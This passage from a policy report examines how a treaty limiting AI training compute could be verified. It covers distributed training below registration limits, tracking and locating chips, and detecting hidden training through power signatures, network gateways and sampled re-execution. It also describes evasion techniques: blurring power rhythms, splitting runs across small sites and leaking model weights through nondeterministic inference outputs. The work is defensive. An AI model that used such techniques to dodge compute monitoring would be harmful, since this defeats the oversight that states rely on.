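Here T is the time in years, and the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates (factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year), T is about four and a half months. Rahman supposes that a strict treaty would reduce growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which makes T about two years. So a treaty that slowed progress would also give a violator longer to work with a small number of chips.

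The next table gives the simulator's cheapest way to reach each of three limits. SB 53 is a California law that requires transparency from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives the size of a well-designed run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

| Size of run | Rule that uses this limit | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one data centre |
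|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | ban in MIRI's draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Distributing a training run across ordinary computers is a poor way to break a high limit. A run a hundred times larger costs more than two thousand times as much, and it produces a worse model than its size suggests. Limited memory forces the violator to train too small a model on far too much data, so at 10^26 FLOP about four-fifths of the computation is wasted.

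Combining ordinary computers is a cheap way to break a low limit on training compute. With 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s can reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's ban in about two years, so a violator would hardly need to distribute the work.

The top of the table is much less certain than the bottom. Rahman's efficiency figures come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. He extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes the violator can find tens of trillions of words or word-pieces of good training text without repeating any. On the other hand, Covenant-72B compressed its traffic about nine times more than was originally assumed practical in the simulator, with almost no loss of quality. Rahman considers it a robust finding that distributed runs can cross the existing thresholds, but sees substantial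 uncertainty in the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

### The memory limit

MIRI responded by changing its definition of a covered cluster. States would now have to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use.

The original definition counted only speed. Some older AI chips are slow for the amount of memory they have, so a site full of them could hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could and still escape registration. According to Rahman, the memory limit reduces the largest model that one unregistered site can train from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would then have to train a smaller model or split a larger one among several sites and accept the resulting losses.

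Both of MIRI's publications say that the violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The April summary says that the change "nearly doubles" the cost, while the full paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The paper's figure is more useful because it applies to a specific case. The number of sites probably matters more than the cost. Each site needs premises, equipment and technicians, so adding sites creates more potential whistleblowers and more places that a challenge inspection could expose.

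The memory limit does little to enforce MIRI's own ban, however. The cheapest hardware that Rahman found for a training run of 10^24 FLOP already stays within 1,280 gigabytes, so the limit would not make such a run more expensive. To prevent one, states would have to know where nearly all the AI chips are.

The change would also require more small owners to register. The A100, NVIDIA's predecessor to the H100, has versions with the same 80 gigabytes of memory but about a third of the speed. Under the original definition, someone could own 50 of these without registering. Under the new one, the limit is 16, the same as for H100s. For newer chips with 144 gigabytes each, the limit would be eight. Rahman considers the burden low and points out that workstations with four to eight GPUs and standard eight-chip servers would remain exempt. But a university department with 20 or 30 ageing A100s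 would have to register them for the first time.

Homes would be unaffected, because gaming cards use a different kind of memory. Rahman also rejects slowing broadband and monitoring internet traffic, the two countermeasures that would affect ordinary households. To have any effect, a speed cap would have to make home connections far slower than they are now, which he thinks the public would never accept. Monitoring would probably fail, because almost all internet traffic is encrypted and a small training site can operate with no more bandwidth than an ordinary American household connection provides. The threat from distributed training is therefore a reason to track AI chips, but a poor reason to monitor what people do online.

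### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Rahman's hypothetical sites use household-grade internet, but each contains AI chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The best-known estimate for ordinary devices comes from *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

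According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not in secret.

Plan A's figure of 5 to 10% of the world's several billion phones and computers would be hundreds of millions of devices. Far fewer would be enough if only raw speed mattered. Suppose that a laptop has 1/300 of the speed of an H100, the low end of the guess in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, and that it runs at half its peak speed. About 10 million such laptops could then carry out 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, if linking them wasted no speed. Plan A's figure makes sense only if most devices are much slower than that, if linking them wastes most of their speed, or if the frontier run is much larger than those of 2025.

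Heavy losses are quite likely. In Rahman's simulator, even a network of several hundred well-equipped sites can lose about 85% of its compute, and nobody has published a frontier-scale run on millions of small devices. So the estimate is plausible, but it supports the claim that the number would be enormous more strongly than it supports 5% over 1%.

The estimate is also for a frontier model, but a treaty might ban much smaller ones. If Plan A's frontier run is about as large as the largest of 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be 500 times smaller. In proportion, it would need only 0.01 to 0.02% of the world's devices, or 500,000 to a million of the five billion in use. Recruiting that many unnoticed would still be very hard, but the margin of safety is much smaller than the original percentage suggests.

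Gaming computers are closer to being useful than phones are. If a top gaming card has a tenth of an H100's speed, about 640 of them could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. Memory is the main obstacle. If each card can train only a 2-billion-parameter model, using that much compute on one would waste most of it. Splitting a bigger model among hundreds of cards over the internet would also waste most of the compute.

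### Limiting or redesigning consumer chips

Consumer computing power could grow until one organisation could quietly collect enough of it for a forbidden training run. Alexander writes that under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware seemed on course to reach about twice its current level, governments could introduce tradable limits, require redesigned chips, or do both. He expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at present rates of growth, or sooner if advanced AI sets off an economic boom.

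Tradable limits would work like those some governments use for pollution. States would fix the total consumer computing power that manufacturers could produce, and manufacturers would buy and sell shares of it. Computers would become more expensive, but nobody would need a licence to own one. Manufacturers could make as many chips as they liked if the chips could not train AI. Alexander thinks redesign is the more likely outcome, in which case the limits might be brief or unnecessary.

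It is not obvious what such a chip would look like. Computer graphics and AI training both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers, so a chip that could not do this arithmetic would be useless for games. Designers could make consumer chips inefficient at training, perhaps by restricting their memory or the connections between them. They could also build hardware that blocks certain software.

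Phones offer a partial precedent for the second approach. *Keep the Future Human* points out that most modern phones and some laptops contain hardware that accepts only approved operating systems and updates, and that these protections have generally proved secure. But checking that a manufacturer has approved an operating system is much easier than recognising AI training among all the programs an owner might write or install. A lock on a home computer would have to recognise training without blocking video editing or scientific work, and many owners would object to it anyway.

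Regulators would also have to define which chips were exempt. IAPS found the same problem in American export controls. It knew of no technical definition separating consumer GPUs from data-centre GPUs that chip designers could not get around, and advised the US government to keep the existing distinction for now. A production limit would give designers an even stronger reason to look for loopholes, because they could sell unlimited numbers of any chip that barely qualified as exempt.

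Redesigning consumer chips would take years to have its full effect, because people would keep using the computers they already owned. Rahman raises the same difficulty with location checks and licences built into AI chips, which manufacturers cannot add to many of the chips already in use. States would therefore have to agree on a safer consumer chip well before ordinary computers became dangerous.

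### When home computers could stay unmonitored

Governments can leave home computers alone as long as a forbidden run would need too many of them to assemble in secret. If the treaty bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, this condition holds by a wide margin. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, it probably still holds, but that depends much more on the small memory of consumer devices. In both cases, the treaty would have to count powerful desktop chips sold for AI work as AI chips, and states would have to track them.

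Better algorithms are the most likely way that combining ordinary computers into a forbidden training run would become practical. At the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the share of the world's devices needed to match today's frontier would fall from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4% in three years. If Alexander is right that consumer hardware production will take until the mid-2030s to double, holding it at its current level until then would offset less than a year of algorithmic progress at that rate. Limits on consumer chips could therefore protect households for long only if algorithmic progress also slowed.

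A new training method could suddenly make ordinary computers far more useful to a violator if it overcame the two main obstacles. At present, copies of a model trained on separate machines drift apart, and small machines cannot hold large models. Companies that want to link their own data centres already have a lawful reason to look for improvements.

Faster internet connections would probably matter less. In Rahman's simulator, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP on small clusters costs $2.8 billion with connections of 10 megabits per second, $31 million with 100 and $13 million with 1,000. At average connection speeds in the United States and China, the cost is already close to $31 million, so slow internet now offers little protection against small clusters of AI chips. Home computers might gain more from faster connections, because they would have to split the model between them and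 exchange data constantly.

The body administering a treaty should monitor how much memory consumer chips have. Ordinary graphics cards now have 32 gigabytes, and it would take almost 180 of them to hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 during training. If they had 320 gigabytes, 18 would be enough. The body could track memory sizes from manufacturers' specifications and sales figures, without inspecting anyone's home.

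## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A verifier can look for a hidden data centre by searching for the building, or by tracking AI chips from the factory and investigating where any missing ones went. Searching works well for very large sites but badly for small ones. Tracking chips works for sites of any size, but only if someone has kept records from the start. Millions of chips left the factory before anyone kept such records for a treaty.

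### Searching from outside

States can do some of the searching without the other side's permission, using methods that arms-control specialists call "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblower reports.

Satellites can photograph a site and measure its heat. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment usually reveals it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared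 with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

In one test with satellite images, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. But a violator can put a site underground or pump its heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Satellite and aerial images show the outside of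 every building in view, including homes, but little about the people inside.

Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night. A verifier can also use the amount of energy to estimate roughly how much computing a site could do. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock too, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. Smaller loads are even harder to pick out. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, an unremarkable load for a mid-size business. The same paper found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. A violator could also keep its load out of the records by generating its own power. The records belong to the electricity companies' customers,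 so a verifier needs the companies' cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues note, espionage.

Customs records would show if a country was importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need. They can also expose smuggling routes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes work by Ramli, who used trade statistics to identify countries through which restricted chips were probably passing. The method misses chips made in the country and older chips already there. It collects information about importers, exporters and shipping companies, and about private buyers if it covers small parcels.

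Banks could flag large payments for AI hardware, much as they now report suspected money laundering. One such report in the early 2010s led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. But a violator could hide behind shell companies, and the search would also cover the bank records of lawful buyers and sellers.

Intercepting communications would add little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Overhead imagery and power monitoring are more useful together than alone. A building may look ordinary from above but draw 10 megawatts, so a violator would have to disguise the building and also hide its power use.

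### Following a chip from factory to disposal

Searching for buildings would matter much less if every new chip went into a known facility. The next table lists the checks a verifier could make during a chip's life. The ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, where "near-term" means the method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Stage | What the verifier checks | Readiness |
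|---|---|---|
| Production | factories, their equipment and their output | usable now for monitoring factories; near-term for full production controls |
| Registration | a unique identity for each chip | near-term |
| Sale and resale | trade data, compared with the register | usable now for trade data |
| Use | the chip's location | near-term with software; research needed for hardware that resists tampering |
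| Inspection | the chips physically present | usable now |
| Disposal | a final entry in the register | near-term, as part of the register |

Production is the easiest stage to watch because few companies are involved. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory. In its notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI suggests monitoring memory production, processor manufacturing, packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could then check the counts against one another. If memory makers shipped enough for a million chips and only 900,000 appeared on the register, inspectors would know to look for the other 100,000. Some of the same factories also make smartphone processors, but inspectors can recognise AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying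 grids of numbers.

Wasil and colleagues also suggest using a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could have made. Inspectors could also take sample chips from the production line. These checks would miss a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today.

Each chip would then receive an identity that its owner could not easily copy. Tiny manufacturing differences could serve as a fingerprint, though the security of this method needs more research. The register would record each chip's owner and location, and each sale would update it. Under MIRI's draft, members of the treaty could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines because a country could join the treaty, build factories, leave, and keep producing chips, whereas a chip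 is useful for only a few years.

Resale is harder to follow, especially when someone buys chips one at a time. Under MIRI's draft, states would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when private buyers assemble a new cluster, but they wouldn't have to register every loose chip. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme is a partial precedent. Its staff check sensitive defence exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

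An owner could also get a working chip off the register by reporting it as scrap, then move it elsewhere. Inspectors could prevent this by watching large batches being destroyed. If states could not stop leaks at all, MIRI's fallback would be to ban production of new AI chips, which would also prevent their permitted uses.

### Checking location by signal travel time

A chip's signals cannot travel faster than light, and this gives verifiers a cheap way to check its location. A trusted computer at a known place (a "landmark server") sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives:

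maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could make it seem closer only by extracting the chip's secret key and giving it to a device near the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because indirect routes and network congestion also cause delays.

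*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already has a secure processing area that could sign the chip's replies to these servers. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund says that the checks are accurate to about 50 miles and that working prototypes exist on H100s. The fund campaigns to make location checks compulsory, so its account is not neutral.

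Locating a chip to within 50 miles is accurate enough for export controls, because it would show that a chip had left Malaysia for China. A treaty also has to catch shorter moves. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 20,000 square kilometres, so a chip could move from a monitored data centre to a warehouse across the city without failing the check. Location checks would therefore have to be combined with inspections of the facility. Inspectors would also have to visit data centres that are disconnected from the internet, because chips there cannot reply to location checks.

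### The US Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gave companies several ways to comply, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and signal-timing checks.

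The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing.

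On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about one in 200 of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. A program on the customer's server sends operating data to NVIDIA, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not given a timetable or an exact method for checking location.

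In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law. Even if it passes, it will cover only chips that leave the United States, so China would hardly accept it as verification of American compliance with a treaty.

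### Moving chips into monitored facilities

MIRI's draft treaty would move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. In its notes on consolidation on the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI argues that today's chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. It expects hardware that is secure against a competent state to take another two to five years to develop. Installing it in existing chips might then take one or two years, provided states already knew where the chips were.

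Large data centres could stay where they are under their current owners, but small clusters might have to move into them. MIRI thinks that states could locate the largest sites within days or weeks, but that moving the small clusters would take longer because the data centres receiving them might need more space.

Intelligence agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own. To find smaller sites, the draft relies on each country's own authorities, who could require owners to report clusters, examine distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send in the police if they suspected concealment. International inspectors would oversee this work. This should work against a company hiding chips from its government, but MIRI acknowledges that it gives much less assurance if the government itself is hiding them.

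Challenge inspections would help fill that gap. Suppose American analysts see unusual cooling equipment on a Chinese warehouse and find that the building draws 10 megawatts. The United States would name the site, and inspectors would go there at short notice, count any AI chips and compare them with the register. If they suspected an underground site, they could use sensors to detect vibration from the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such sensors useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

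The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for short-notice inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres. That is a twentieth of the area within 50 miles of a chip's last known location, so that location would rarely be enough to direct an inspection.

Small sites are also easier to clear before inspectors arrive. A lorry could remove a container with 100 chips overnight, but a 10-megawatt cooling plant would take too long to dismantle. The treaty may also limit the number of inspections. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 a year. A similar quota would be enough for a few large suspected sites but far too small for thousands of small ones.

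### Chips sold before the treaty

A new register can track chips from manufacture, but it cannot establish where every chip already sold is now. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and had no legal power to demand records, so states could do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

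Even a small share of missing chips can provide a lot of computing power. Suppose production records show a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors locate 98% of them, leaving 100,000 missing. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the missing chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

| Share located | Chips missing | FLOP in a year | Comparison |
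|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500,000 | 6.2 × 10^27 | 12 times the largest known run of late 2025 |
| 98% | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.5 times that run |
| 99.8% | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | a quarter of that run |
| 99.98% | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | just above the EU's threshold |
| 99.998% | 100 | 1.2 × 10^24 | just above the ban in MIRI's draft |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that one violator holds all the missing chips and runs them together efficiently. In reality, some would be broken, and others would sit in small clusters that owners need not register. Scattering the 100,000 chips in groups of 16 would require 6,250 sites, and linking those sites would waste much of the chips' computing power.

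The size of the stock is also uncertain. If the records undercounted it by only 50,000 chips, or 1%, then 150,000 would be missing instead of 100,000. Even finding 98% of a known stock could therefore leave enough chips missing for a frontier training run.

Hidden chips wear out, so the gap would shrink if no new ones escaped, but better algorithms could outpace this. If a third of the hidden chips failed each year, about 30% would be left after three years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, those remaining chips could do eight times as much as the whole stock could at the start. Negotiators could instead limit the treaty to what states can detect, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did by leaving out underground nuclear tests. But a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is at the edge of reliable detection, could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

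### Whose records a search would open

A register of data-centre chips would mostly name companies and public institutions. It could list each chip's identity, its owner and the building that houses it, without recording who uses it or for what. A search for unregistered chips, however, starts by looking at people and businesses who may have nothing to do with AI.

Searching for small groups of undeclared chips could expose private information about many people and businesses that aren't hiding any. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home. A search of electricity data for loads that small would have to include households, whose meter readings can reveal when people are at home or asleep. Even a search for 100-kilowatt loads would cover millions of American businesses, including supermarkets and cold stores. Searches of payment records could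 expose film studios, universities and gamers who buy graphics cards, and customs searches could reach anyone who orders computer parts from abroad.

Treaty drafters could prevent much of this by limiting the criteria that investigators may use. A minimum of 1 megawatt for general electricity searches would exclude every ordinary home. The verifier would lose little, because Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing distinctive about a 100-kilowatt data centre's power use. Electricity companies could run the search themselves, on business accounts only, and pass on a customer's name only if a second kind of evidence pointed to the same building. Below 1 megawatt, investigators would need a specific lead, such as a delivery of chips that later disappeared from the register.

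The rules on payments could cover only buyers who spend at least $500,000 a year with sellers of data-centre chips, roughly the 2025 price of 16 H100s. Customs searches could exclude consumer graphics cards. A smuggler could stay below the payment minimum by splitting an order among several shell companies. Lowering the minimum would expose many more lawful buyers, whereas tracking the chips' serial numbers would show whether separate orders had ended up in the same building.

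## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

After a verifier has found a data centre and counted its chips, it still has to establish what the chips are computing. An operator might declare that all 10,000 of its chips are answering customers' requests while using a third of them to train a forbidden model.

Methods for checking what a declared data centre is doing differ in how much they expose. A power meter shows only how heavily a site is being used, while taps on the network cables copy the data that chips exchange. Chips could also sign records of what they ran. A verifier can also rerun some of the work, but this requires access to the code, the data and the model, at least inside a sealed machine. The methods that reveal least are generally the easiest to fool, so most proposals combine several.

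### Power and other physical measurements

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a verifier looking for this rhythm with a meter on a whole facility's power supply. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they used a sonar method for tracking a changing frequency. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods when the site was mainly running inference. The meter needs only two readings a second.

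An operator can blur the rhythm by making some training steps much longer than others. This was the only one of eight disguises that worked well. The best version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the verifier still caught 87% of those runs within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model, which a state with plenty of chips might accept.

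All the power data in this study came from a simulation, because operators keep measurements of whole facilities secret. The simulated training followed published measurements, but the researchers had to design the inference pattern themselves. The method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so processing a large batch of documents with a finished model could also trigger it. When the power equipment between the chips and the meter smoothed out nearly all the rhythm, detection fell to about half.

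Sensors closer to the chips show much more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second samples. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power use when the chip updated the model's weights.

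Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The most successful disguise trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed the brief training updates into a lot of ordinary inference. The program caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Their program had learned from examples of training, so it might miss training disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead built a monitor that learned only from recordings of the declared work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

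The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before investigating. Kimpson tested only one chip running one small model.

An operator could also sabotage the recordings by mixing training into them. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training and showed no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings, and later run some known training to check that the monitor still worked. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor based on a few minutes of one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

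### Traffic between chips and out of the building

Chips that train one model together have to combine their results, while chips that serve separate customers do not. Network taps, which copy the data on a cable, could be placed between groups of chips to show which groups were working together. The copied data could also show whether the work matched the declaration.

The volume of network traffic is weaker evidence of what a data centre is doing than the contents of that traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers using network equipment to limit bandwidth so that a cluster could do some kinds of work and not others. A low enough limit between groups of chips would let each group serve customers but make ordinary large-scale training very slow. However, training methods such as DiLoCo need so little traffic that the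 limit would now have to be much tighter.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues in June 2026, proposes monitoring the cables that enter and leave the data centre instead. They reason that a hidden training run is of little use if the operator cannot get the results out. All traffic would pass through a gateway, which would calculate a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but cannot be used to reconstruct the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later choose some of them and require the operator to produce the original data and show which computation created it.

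The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. It would overwrite the parts of each data packet that a sender can normally choose, using random numbers that both sides helped generate. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried little information. Optical splitters would let each side see what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust a chip made by the other.

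Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a site with 100,000 chips might send 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. But they point out that commercial equipment already performs similar tasks at high speed. Storage looks affordable. In the worst case, the operator would keep 1,260 petabytes a year, including the text of customers' conversations. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

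A larger problem is that an AI model's answers can carry hidden information. Repeating the same inference on the same model can give slightly different results, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can use them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would largely prevent this leakage, and DeepSeek has released some. The gateway also wouldn't catch a signal sent by radio or through the power line, so guards would have to make sure that data could leave only through the monitored cables.

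### Records signed by the chips

The most direct evidence of what a chip has done would come from the chip itself. It could record which program and model it ran and sign the record with a secret key. Some chips already do this to assure cloud customers that nobody has altered their software.

Ordinary activity readings from chips are much less trustworthy. AI chips already report their power use, temperature and data traffic, and a study by Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to identify training with 98% accuracy. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's own software collects these readings, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones recorded during permitted work.

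Records signed by a chip would be harder to forge, but both states would have to trust the chip. China might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way to spy on it, and the United States might suspect that the owner had tampered with the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique can show that a chip is free of such sabotage by a highly capable state. Unlike a software fault, a malicious circuit cannot be patched after the chip is installed.

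### Repeating a sample of the work

Most detailed proposals use a version of the procedure in Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* He proposed that software built into AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a violation.

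Later versions add random sampling of all the site's work and rely less on the chips. They work roughly like this:

1. The operator records everything the site does. A training record contains the code, the data and the model's weights at the beginning and end of a short stretch. An inference record contains a request, the answer and the version of the model that produced it.
2. The operator or a network tap calculates a hash of each record and gives it to the verifier straight away. The operator keeps the record itself but can no longer change it unnoticed.
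3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads those records into a trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the work. If the record is true, the declared code and data will turn the first set of weights into the second. The verifier learns only whether they did.
5. The verifier adds up all the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done in that time.

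Sampling makes this affordable. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier draws *k* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random draws have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% are false and 3,200 draws have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

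The total number of records hardly matters. Suppose each record covers one hour of work by an eight-chip server. A site with 10,000 chips would produce 2.7 million records over 90 days. Repeating the work in 300 of them would take 300 server-hours, so ten similar servers could finish in 30 hours.

The 95% figure depends on several assumptions. The verifier must choose records at random after the operator has committed to them, and the operator must not be able to predict the choice. Repeating the recorded work must always reveal a false record. If the test recognised only half of the false records, the chance would drop to 78%. The operator also has to produce every record that the verifier requests, so the treaty must treat a "lost" record as a failure. The calculation covers only work that the operator recorded, truthfully or not, and excludes work left out of the records altogether.

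The sample must also be large enough to detect the violation the treaty is meant to catch. The next table assumes that chips run at 40% of peak speed for 90 days and that false records account for the time spent on a hidden training run.

| Size of site | Hidden training run | Share of records that are false | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 32% | 8 |
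| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 3.2% | 91 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2% | 91 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 0.32% | 921 |

Even 921 draws would be manageable. Making sure the test detects a false record is harder. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an operator could design code and data that pass when a verifier repeats only part of the work. A small trusted cluster also could not reproduce a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips at once.

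*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a partial solution to the size problem. It describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt its private model. The company divides the model into blocks, saves the values that pass between them and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer can then choose one block at one stage of training, and a secured processor reruns only that piece. But customers have to trust the processor's manufacturer, which rival states might refuse to do.

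*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for an agreement between hostile states, avoids this by using several simple machines from different suppliers and comparing their results. The machines would run in a guarded room with no outside connection. The draft also leaves open the use of zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. These proofs are not yet reliable enough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite work by Gong and others in which a "hollow" model could pass a proof of inference using little compute.

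### Adding up the compute

Sampling can confirm that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may have done other work too. To check for this, the verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the total declared computation with the site's capacity. If the declared work used only 60% of that capacity, the verifier needs evidence that the chips were idle for the rest of the time.

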